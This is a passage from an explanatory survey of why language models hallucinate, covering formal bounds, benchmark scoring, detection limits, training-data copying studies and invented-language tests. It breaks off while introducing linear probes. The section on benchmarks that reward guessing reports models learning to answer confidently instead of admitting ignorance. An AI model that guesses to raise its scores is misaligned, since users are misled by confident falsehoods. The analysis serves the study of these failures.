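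Post-training can change the objective. When an automatic grader rewards a reasoning model for correct results, correctness becomes part of training, so premise 2 is false for that stage. The AI researcher Owain Evans describes a less direct route in a dialogue on how models give truthful answers. In his view, fine-tuning for truthfulness favours answers that resemble those of reliable sources. A model also draws on many human answers at once, much as an average of many forecasts beats most individual forecasters. Combining answers fails when nearly everyone who wrote about a question shares the same bias.

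Evans nevertheless accepts part of the sceptics' case. He suspects that a model that answers without writing out any reasoning usually hasn't weighed the evidence for its answer. He compares it to people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem but have never read the proof. He presents these points as quick takes and labels some as speculative.

Basic generation has no separate test for truth, as the argument claims, but it doesn't follow that accurate output is a coincidence. A thermometer has no step that tests its readings either, yet they are accurate because its construction makes them follow the temperature. The missing test matters most where the training text gave the model little information, because the model can still write fluently there and no test stops it. The theorems below estimate how many falsehoods to expect in that situation.

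### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements such as that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A reader cannot use a rule to work out whether such a statement is true, but someone who has learned to add can judge sums they have never seen.

Suppose the training data contain a million reports of lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next report describes a lunch not yet in the data at about one half. A model that predicts well should therefore give about half of its probability to lunches it hasn't seen. But for every real lunch there are a vast number of false combinations of person, food, place and day. The model can't distinguish the unseen real lunches from the false ones,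 so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. When the model generates lunch reports, about half will be false.

The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. For a model that generates statements, Kalai and Vempala group together all statements that the model produces with the same probability, and require their average frequency in real text to match it. They measure any departure from this as "miscalibration". In its simplest form, their bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

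$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. In the lunch example, if miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.47.

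The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that each document contains at most one such fact, all training statements are true, and the model writes without a prompt. Its most important assumption is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but plainly false for arithmetic.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to err on arithmetic, or on facts that the training data repeat. Kalai and Vempala point out that titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the invented references that chatbots became notorious for need another explanation. One possible explanation is that a network has too little capacity to store all these titles. If so, consulting a database while writing would help, even one built only from the training text. They also say that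 their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though this worsens calibration.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration is not enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model innovates whenever the data leave out a substantial share of the facts. Under their assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this, as long as the model keeps making new statements. An earlier version of the bound left open the possibility that more data would be enough, because it guaranteed nothing for a large enough corpus.

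This doesn't prove that a model can be truthful only by repeating what it has read, because the framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth", as Das and Srivastava note. It counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. The proof also keeps the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that writes a correct sum it has never seen is innovating, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because a model that can add has good grounds for preferring some unseen sums to others. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than shows, that models can't work out new truths.

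### From judging statements to writing them

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, published a more general result in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It relates how often a model writes errors to how well its own probabilities separate valid statements from false ones.

Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the training distribution *p*, and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. A model $\hat p$ can serve as a judge in this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{iiv}$ is the share of items that this judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

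$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{iiv}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that a text from the model is one the judge accepts and the same probability for a text from the training distribution. The inequality holds for any model if the training distribution contains no errors, but it is of little use unless errors greatly outnumber valid texts and δ is small.

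The proof takes only a few lines. The judge goes wrong by rejecting valid texts or accepting errors, so

$$2\cdot\text{err}_{iiv}=p(V\setminus A)+\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}$$

Every error in *A* has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model, so the last term is at most $\hat p(E\cap A)$. The first term equals 1 − *p*(*A*), which is at most 1 − $\hat p$(*A*) + δ. Here 1 − $\hat p$(*A*) is the model's total probability for rejected texts, which include both errors and valid texts. The rejected valid texts have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has at most 1/|*E*|. Adding these bounds gives $2\cdot\text{err}_{iiv}\le\text{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$, which rearranges to the inequality.

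The same bound holds for questions instead of bare statements, using the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", though the training text always gives a date. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 60% of the people in the questions and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the rest. Its probability for each guessed date is 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects the right date for everyone whose birthday the model doesn't know. Those dates make up 40% of the valid half of the test, which gives a misclassification rate of 0.20. The table compares this model with two others that know the same 60% but treat the remaining people differently.

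| What the model does when it doesn't know | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date | 0.20 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.40 | none | 0 |
| Finds the date in a complete register | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for the guessing model. The abstaining model is no better at recognising the unknown birthdays, but it escapes the bound because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, which makes δ large. The model with the register escapes because it can tell right dates from wrong ones. A real register would have gaps, and the model would have to guess or abstain on the missing birthdays.

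Pretraining does not favour the abstaining model. If δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would lower the training loss, so a well-trained network should end up with a small δ. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore predicts errors from models that have only been pretrained, and it says that hallucinations are inevitable only for those models. Its counterexample is a program that uses a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

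The inequality also bears on the argument from indifference, because it limits how poorly a model that rarely generates errors can distinguish true statements from false ones. If a model with δ near zero gives wrong birthdays only 4% of the time, its probabilities must separate right dates from random wrong ones with at most about 2.3% mistakes. A calibrated model that rarely errs therefore cannot treat true and false continuations alike. But the false items in this test are random, so a model could pass it while still confusing the truth with a popular misconception.

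For facts without a pattern, the paper replaces the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a definite answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the paper predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal guarantee is weaker because it subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

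Some errors are not caused by missing facts. Asked ten separate times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, answered 2 or 3. A web search would not have helped, but the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the correct answer, one, by spelling the word out letter by letter. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes DeepSeek-V3's failure to a poor fit between the model and the task, made worse by tokens that hide individual letters.

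### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to abstain, so the authors also have to explain why it hasn't ended hallucination. They blame tests that don't penalize wrong guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

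They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer is right with probability *q*, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a mistake loses one point, and an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2. With *t* = 0.75, a mistake loses three points, so the same answer has an expected score of −0.6 and the model should abstain.

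The calculation shows which behaviour the scoring rewards, but not how strongly developers train their models towards benchmark scores. It also doesn't provide the confidence estimate a model would need to follow the rule. OpenAI's paper notes that even for systems that can search, right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing whenever the search gives no clear answer.

### Whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations

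A separate checker could catch a model's errors, if someone could build one. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when this is possible in principle. Their framework has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and one of them is the actual world. A detector sees the actual world's true statements one at a time. It can check whether a given statement is true in a given listed world, and whether the language model would produce it. After each new statement, it gives a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always right.

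They prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same true statements. Researchers have known since the 1960s that the linguistic version of this problem, identifying a language from correct sentences alone, is impossible for most collections of languages.

A street with an unknown number of houses shows the difficulty. The street may end at some house or go on for ever, and the model's output states that every house number exists. The detector receives only real house numbers, possibly with repeats. If the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on keep coming, it must at some point accept the claim, since the street may be endless. Suppose it does so after house 57, and then only numbers up to 57 appear. A street of 57 houses could produce the same list, so the detector must eventually reject the claim. If house 58 then appears and the numbers keep rising,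 it must eventually accept the claim again. On an endless street, a suitable order of house numbers can keep the detector changing its verdict for ever.

Labeled false examples solve the problem. If the detector is also given "there is a house 58" with the label "false", it can reject the model at once. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with a label on every statement, detection is possible for any list of worlds. The detector only has to report a hallucination when it receives a statement that is labeled false and that the model would produce. If the model produces any falsehood, the detector will eventually receive such a statement.

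The impossibility depends on some worlds containing all the truths of another world and more, as a longer street includes every house of a shorter one. If the smaller world is the real one, true examples can never rule out the larger. If every question has exactly one right answer, no world contains another. Seeing "Canberra" as the capital of Australia rules out every world where the capital is Sydney, and true statements are enough in the long run. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give the multiples of each whole number as an example of a collection where true examples are not enough, though this does not affect the theorem. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right set.

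The paper presents its results as support for training on human feedback, which includes examples of bad answers. The results do show that such examples can make a decisive difference. But the possibility result sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs, and there is no way to tell when it has seen enough. The detector also gives a single verdict on everything the model could write, and one possible falsehood affects that verdict as much as a thousand. An editor therefore can't use it to find out whether a particular sentence is true.

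A system that checks an answer against a particular document also does not test for truth. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, because a program that could compare the answer with the source could filter out mismatches. Such a filter would test only whether the source supports the answer.

### Errors that accumulate token by token

An older argument, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, locates the problem in generation itself. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably away from anything correct. If that probability is the same at every token and independent of what went before, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

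$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.01, the probability that an answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. If the assumptions were right, long answers would almost always be wrong.

Independent errors and a constant error rate are poor assumptions for text. Suppose that a model makes no errors on half of the subjects people ask about, and has an error risk of 0.02 per token on the other half. The average risk at the first token is still 0.01, but after 500 tokens about half of the answers are correct, because all the errors are in answers about the second half of the subjects. The risk can also vary within an answer. Choosing a date or a name is risky, while finishing the sentence around it mostly isn't, and an argument may be safe once the first few decisions are right. If the risk at token *k* were 0.1/*k*², even a very long answer would be correct with a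 probability of about 0.84.

The formula also leaves out recovery. If a draft goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, but a wrong draft gets back on track with probability 0.05, it will be on track about 83% of the time in the long run. Jia and Mu's results with planted errors suggest that how well real models recover depends on the task, and Zhang and colleagues' snowballing examples show that a model may defend an early mistake instead.

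Training on one token at a time does not by itself cause errors, at least statistically. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict the next token is the same as training it to predict whole documents. Kalai and Vempala make this point but add that limited computation may still cause errors. Anyone can read out a finished book word by word in a single pass, but writing it usually took many revisions. Similarly, a model that has to commit to each word as it goes may lack the computation to detect that a sentence has no true ending. Room to work on a draft before answering could help.

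## Comparisons with training text and tests on unfamiliar tasks

The theorems about unseen facts assume that a model cannot distinguish an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. Whether it can depends on what it learns from its training text. A model that learns only wording can be right only where somebody has already written the answer or something close to it, while a model that also learns methods can work out answers that nobody has written down. Researchers investigate this by comparing models' output with training text and by setting tasks in which familiar wording leads to the wrong answer.

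### Copying, counting and interpolating

People who say that a model generates text by similarity to its training data may mean that it copies stored passages, follows counts of short word sequences, or interpolates between internal representations.

Language models do copy some of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that, given the opening line of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, assigns overwhelmingly high probability to the exact text that follows. No general feature of English would make that wording so likely, so the model must have memorised the passage, and a copied passage is as reliable as its source.

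A model that predicts from counts of word sequences, as n-gram models do, can produce sentences that nobody has written. It will tend to be right when the last few words determine the answer and unreliable otherwise.

Interpolation is harder to define. A neural network turns text into lists of numbers, and texts with related content tend to get similar lists. Suppose a network has learned that 20 + 30 = 50 and 20 + 50 = 70. If its numbers for "40" lie between those for "30" and "50", it may answer 60 to 20 + 40 without having seen that sum. The answer is correct even though it comes from similarity, and a network that could do this for every sum would be able to add. The claim that a model only interpolates therefore implies no limit on what it can get right unless someone also specifies how the model represents text as numbers.

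### Why a model is not a table of transitions

Counting which tokens follow each context soon becomes impractical as contexts get longer, because most possible contexts never appear in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain 4.6 trillion tokens. The table compares that figure with the number of possible contexts for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

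| Tokens of context | Possible contexts | Possible contexts per training token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 27 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³⁴ |

A full table for two-token contexts would need 125 trillion probabilities, about 4,000 times the number of parameters in a 32-billion-parameter model. Most longer contexts are gibberish, but *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that roughly $T\,b^{K-1}$ are sensible, where *T* is the vocabulary size, *K* the length of the context and *b* the number of tokens that can sensibly follow at each point. Even if *b* were only 10, there would be 5 × 10²³ sensible contexts of 20 tokens, or about 100 billion for every token of training text. A table could leave out every context that never occurred in the training text, but then it would have no probabilities to use when a user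 typed a new one.

Formally, a language model is a Markov chain over whole contexts, at least while no outside tool adds text. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) develops this equivalence for the way models generate text. But knowing this tells us little about what the network computes. For example, two programs could write out the sum of two numbers digit by digit, one by adding and the other by looking up the answer in an enormous list. In both, the text so far determines the next digit, so both are Markov chains. They also have exactly the same transition probabilities, so we can't use those to tell which program can add.

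Networks also seem to be poor at pure counting. Earlier work proved that transformers can represent any model based on counts of short sequences. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested whether transformers learn such models from examples. They did worse than simple counting methods when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary, so that what follows one context gives no information about what follows another. This suggests that transformers do well on real language partly because its contexts have something in common.

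### How much of the wording is new

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how much of a model's wording occurs in its training data. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and indexed all 334 billion tokens of the training data. Each model wrote 500 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. For token sequences of each length, the researchers calculated the share that did not appear in the training data. People also reuse common phrases, so the researchers compared the models' texts with Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the training data's cutoff date.

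| Length of sequence | New in text by the largest model | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Nearly all the ten-token sequences were new, so copying long passages cannot explain most of the output. But the model repeated long sequences more often than people did. Its longest match with the training data was 376 tokens, against 66 for the human texts. Many of the repeated passages were software licences and standard code. One 64-token stretch of the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the training data. Larger models repeated more than smaller ones, and sampling that favoured likely tokens also increased repetition. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token sequences fell to 71%.

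New wording does not show that a sentence is true. Suppose that the whole training text is "the capital of Australia is Canberra", "Canberra is a planned city" and "Sydney is a harbour city". One model writes "the capital of Australia is a planned city" and another writes "the capital of Australia is a harbour city". In each sentence, all seven word pairs appear in the training text, but one of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences are new. The true sentence and the false one therefore get identical novelty scores. The scores also do not show whether the first model inferred something about Canberra or switched between two remembered sentences at the word "is". Merrill and colleagues point out that nonsense also scores as new.

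In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ordinary prompts with deliberate attempts to extract training text from three open models without post-training, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. Each extraction attempt supplied the first 50 tokens of a training document. The ordinary prompts were sentences that did not occur in the training data. The models wrote ten continuations of up to 256 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts.

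The longest match with training text in a continuation averaged 25 to 32 tokens after extraction prompts and 13 to 18 after ordinary sentences. Exact copies at least 50 tokens long made up 14 to 52 in 10,000 continuations of extraction prompts and at most 3 in 10,000 continuations of ordinary sentences. But when the models had no prompt or just one common word, they reproduced about as much training text as they did after extraction prompts, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and corpus. Most of that text was licences, code and templates.

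*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) provides some evidence about current commercial models too. In its experiment, GPT models including GPT-6-sol wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. The older source papers had probably been in the models' training data. The new papers shared some 13-word sequences with the originals, including a standard literature reference, the titles in the prompts and a widely published table, but showed no sign that the models had reproduced the older papers. The experiment compared the new papers with particular papers, not with the training data, so it would have missed any passage copied from elsewhere.

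### What a match can show

Exact matching misses copied text that has been reworded. For example, renaming the variables in a copied function breaks any long match at each changed name. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace, a tool for finding exact matches, did poorly on code changed in this way when passages were longer than 15 tokens. The absence of a match therefore shows only that the exact wording is new.

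In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the training data by meaning so that they could catch paraphrases. They used a network to convert passages into lists of numbers, retrieved the most similar training passages, and divided each similarity score by the typical score for new human text. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as new human writing. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, the SmolLM models scored about 1 and the SmolLM2 models a little higher. Scores were higher still without a prompt. The largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems.

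The researchers knew that a false answer could look original, so for some tasks they kept only correct ones, but correctness can be hard to judge. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, which indicates a very close match to the training data. The version with post-training warned of a blocked digestive system and scored only 0.51. The researchers counted both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through. The second answer may have scored as original partly because it exaggerated the danger.

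Matches are also easy to misread. OLMoTrace searches the full training data of OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer, and shows the user the longest and least common ones with their source documents. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One line of the solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, also appeared in the post-training data. But anyone who did this calculation in the usual notation would write nearly the same line, and the solver still has to know to use it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A document can contain the same false statement as the answer.

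*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's working, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The paper takes this as a sign that the overlap is in the reasoning around a judgment and not in the judgment itself. That reading is doubtful because the decision is presumably much shorter than the working, and the method favours long and unusual stretches of text, so it would rarely pick up a decision.

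### How well short-sequence rules predict a model

A model could follow counts of short sequences without repeating a long passage, so the novelty figures don't test the counting account. To test it, Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then compared their predictions with those of 378 rules based on counts from the training data. Each rule looked at up to seven recent tokens, and could keep a token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule might count what followed "the [any word] dog" in the training data.

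For every token, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. The rule's most likely next token then matched the model's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures are weaker support for the counting account than they appear, because Nguyen chose each rule after the model had made its prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, some rule will often agree. One fixed rule, which uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data, matched the model only 56.7% of the time.

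Nguyen is clear that the results describe the model's predictions without explaining them. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies. The training history also counts against the simplest version of the stochastic parrot account. During training, the model's predictions first moved towards rules that used up to four tokens and then away from them, but kept moving closer to the longer rules. The models were small, with 160 million parameters in the main one, and Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules.

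### Facts and methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that most affected an answer, whether or not they shared its wording. Removing each document and retraining the model would be far too expensive, so they used an estimate called an influence function:

$$\text{influence}(x)\approx-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

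Here *L*(*x*) is the training loss on document *x*, *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, and *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss. The two gradients describe how *L*(*x*) and *f* change with the parameters. The result estimates how much more probable the answer would become if training gave the document more weight.

The researchers applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by influence for each of 80 questions. Half of the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other half required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for the answer.

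| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found intermediate steps in documents that had not ranked as influential, so missing answers don't fully explain the difference. Documents that showed a method ranked highly instead. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation.

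The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such easy sums, particularly since the influential documents they found were so relevant. Their study also left out the effect of post-training and used kinds of problem that the models usually got right.

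If the result holds, one model can depend on similar text in different ways for different questions. To say when a library opened, it needs somebody to have written down the year, and it will probably repeat a common mistake. But it can give the correct slope for a combination of numbers that nobody has used before. This matches the distinction in Kalai and Vempala's theorem between arbitrary facts and facts that follow a rule.

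### The argument from combined skills

Counting what the training text could have contained is another way to show that a model goes beyond it. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* describes an argument of this kind by the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal. They use two sets of points, one for pieces of text and one for skills, such as recognising irony or dividing numbers. Lines connect each text to the skills it requires. As a model improves at prediction, it fails on fewer texts, so more skills are connected mainly to texts on which it succeeds. The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. In the theory, making a model ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine at the same level of competence.

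According to the article, 1,000 skills can be combined four at a time in about a trillion ways, too many for a model to have seen them all in training. But that figure counts each ordering of the same four skills separately. Ignoring order, there are about 41 billion sets. If each of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training set used 20 skills, each would contain 4,845 sets of four, or about 16 trillion in total, counting repeats. The number of possible combinations alone therefore does not show that a given set was new to the model.

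The argument is much stronger for six skills. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of six, and the same documents could cover at most 9% of them. Arora's team also tested models by asking for a few sentences that used randomly chosen skills on a randomly chosen topic, which makes it even less likely that a model had seen an example before. GPT-4, for instance, wrote a short passage on duelling that combined a metaphor, a statistical inference, everyday physics and a self-serving excuse. Arora said GPT-4 passed 10% to 15% of the tests with six skills.

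To automate the scoring, the team had GPT-4 grade its own output and that of other models. Arora defended this by saying that the model does not remember having written the text. GPT-4 could still favour its own style or miss errors that come from its own misunderstandings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the work the most rigorous demonstration he had seen that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot. If the scores are right, they are good evidence against copying, and fairly good evidence against stitching phrases together at random. The scores don't measure whether the text is true. Arora acknowledged this, describing the work as an argument for originality and saying that a model that writes what nobody has written "has to hallucinate".

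### Languages that no one has written

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented languages to test models when the wording that training makes likely conflicts with what an instruction means. Julia Witte Zimmerman, Calla Beauregard and colleagues described the rules of these languages to models in ordinary English and gave no examples of the correct output. They searched eight training corpora for 19 distinctive phrases from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

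The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. They ran Qwen with and without written reasoning and counted it as two models. Only Llama was a base model, meaning it had pretraining but no post-training. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule at a temperature of 0.7, usually from three wordings of the prompt.

#### Using rare letter pairs

In the baseline condition, the model wrote an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. A second prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. A third prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models simply repeat what is in the prompt, the last two conditions should give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in the output. "Cleaned" means the researchers removed material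 around the story, such as English commentary or written reasoning.

| Model | Baseline | Pairs only shown | Pairs used as a language | Pairs used as a language, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.030 | 0.328 | 0.707 |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.629 |
| Qwen without reasoning | 0 | 0.042 | 0.396 | not reported |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | not reported |

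In four of the five cases, instructing the model to use the pairs had a far larger effect than only showing them. Llama used slightly more pairs when instructed than at baseline, but the difference between instruction and exposure alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). This is an important weakness because Llama is a base model, the closest thing in the experiment to what Bender originally described. The strong results come from models with post-training, which may have taught them to follow such instructions or brought out an ability they already had.

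The researchers also acknowledge that the prompts differed in more than the role of the letter pairs. A copying error left one condition with two wordings of the prompt instead of three. Writing strings of rare pairs is also easy. A model could do it by repeating items from the list whenever a prompt asks for a new language, without giving the strings any grammar or meaning.

#### Unrelated verbs and translation

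A second group of rules makes that explanation less plausible. The models had to put an irrelevant extra verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One version also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so following this instruction goes against a strong pattern. In every model, including Llama, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter instruction, but on average the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

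The translation tasks had answer keys. In one, the models had to translate between two invented systems while applying about 15 constraints. The first system marks the past tense with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz". The second uses "-jx" for the past, "-kz" for the present and "-qw" for the future, so a model that copies the ending of a past-tense verb puts it in the future tense. All five models came closer to the answer than random strings did. A partly copied sentence could probably do the same, but some outputs were exactly right.

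A harder task used numbers and punctuation marks, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0. With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen network did no better than GPT-4o, so writing out intermediate steps seems to have made most of the difference.

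The exact translations are the experiment's best evidence against the strong version of the parrot hypothesis. Rules about which symbols usually occur together would not produce them, because the prompt gives the symbols new roles. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes produce such translations, and do not claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. They examined only the models' outputs, so they cannot say how the models represented the rules, or whether a model that failed had misinterpreted a rule or only had trouble applying it. The paper covers part of a larger set of rules, and the researchers call their comparisons between models exploratory.

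### Familiar tasks with a change

A model that can follow a new rule may still be misled by a familiar question. A well-known riddle is "Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel?" If the question is changed to compare two kilograms of feathers with one kilogram of steel, a model that matches the wording will say that they weigh the same. Researchers can use altered tasks like this to test for dependence on patterns without access to the training data.

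*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* cites GSM-Symbolic, a test in which Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that strong scores on school arithmetic problems can fall after controlled changes to the problems. Nguyen mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Ruis and colleagues note that several studies link success at reasoning tasks to how often similar problems occur in the training data. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia's largest model predicted the end of a sequence better if the sequence had occurred in training, and better still if it had occurred often. They warn that this could distort multiple-choice tests, since the label "a)" is more than twice as common in the training data as "d)".

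The size of a drop in score affects what it shows. Suppose a model solves 95% of the original problems and 85% of the same problems with new numbers. Remembered answers cannot explain the 85%, because the old answers are now wrong. They may explain some of the ten-point drop, although the new numbers might also make the problems harder. A model that relied entirely on familiar wording would get almost all the altered problems wrong. A moderate drop therefore suggests that the model uses a general method but also depends somewhat on familiar cases, as one would expect if the influence results are right.

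These findings come from models from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models have solved open mathematical problems, but that does not show how often a small change to a familiar question still misleads them. A person working on an open problem knows it is unfamiliar, whereas an altered riddle looks like one with a known answer.

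## What the inside of a model shows about knowledge and planning

To find out how a model represents a fact or a rule, researchers have to look inside the network. As the network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Every later word depends on these activations, and they may contain information that the next word doesn't reveal, such as uncertainty about a name or a plan for the end of a sentence.

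### Reading activations and changing them

Yeom and colleagues' classifiers for right and wrong answers were probes: small programs that researchers train to predict some property from activations. To learn whether a network registers truth, for example, they run it on thousands of statements labelled true or false, train the probe on most of the resulting activations and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

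$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

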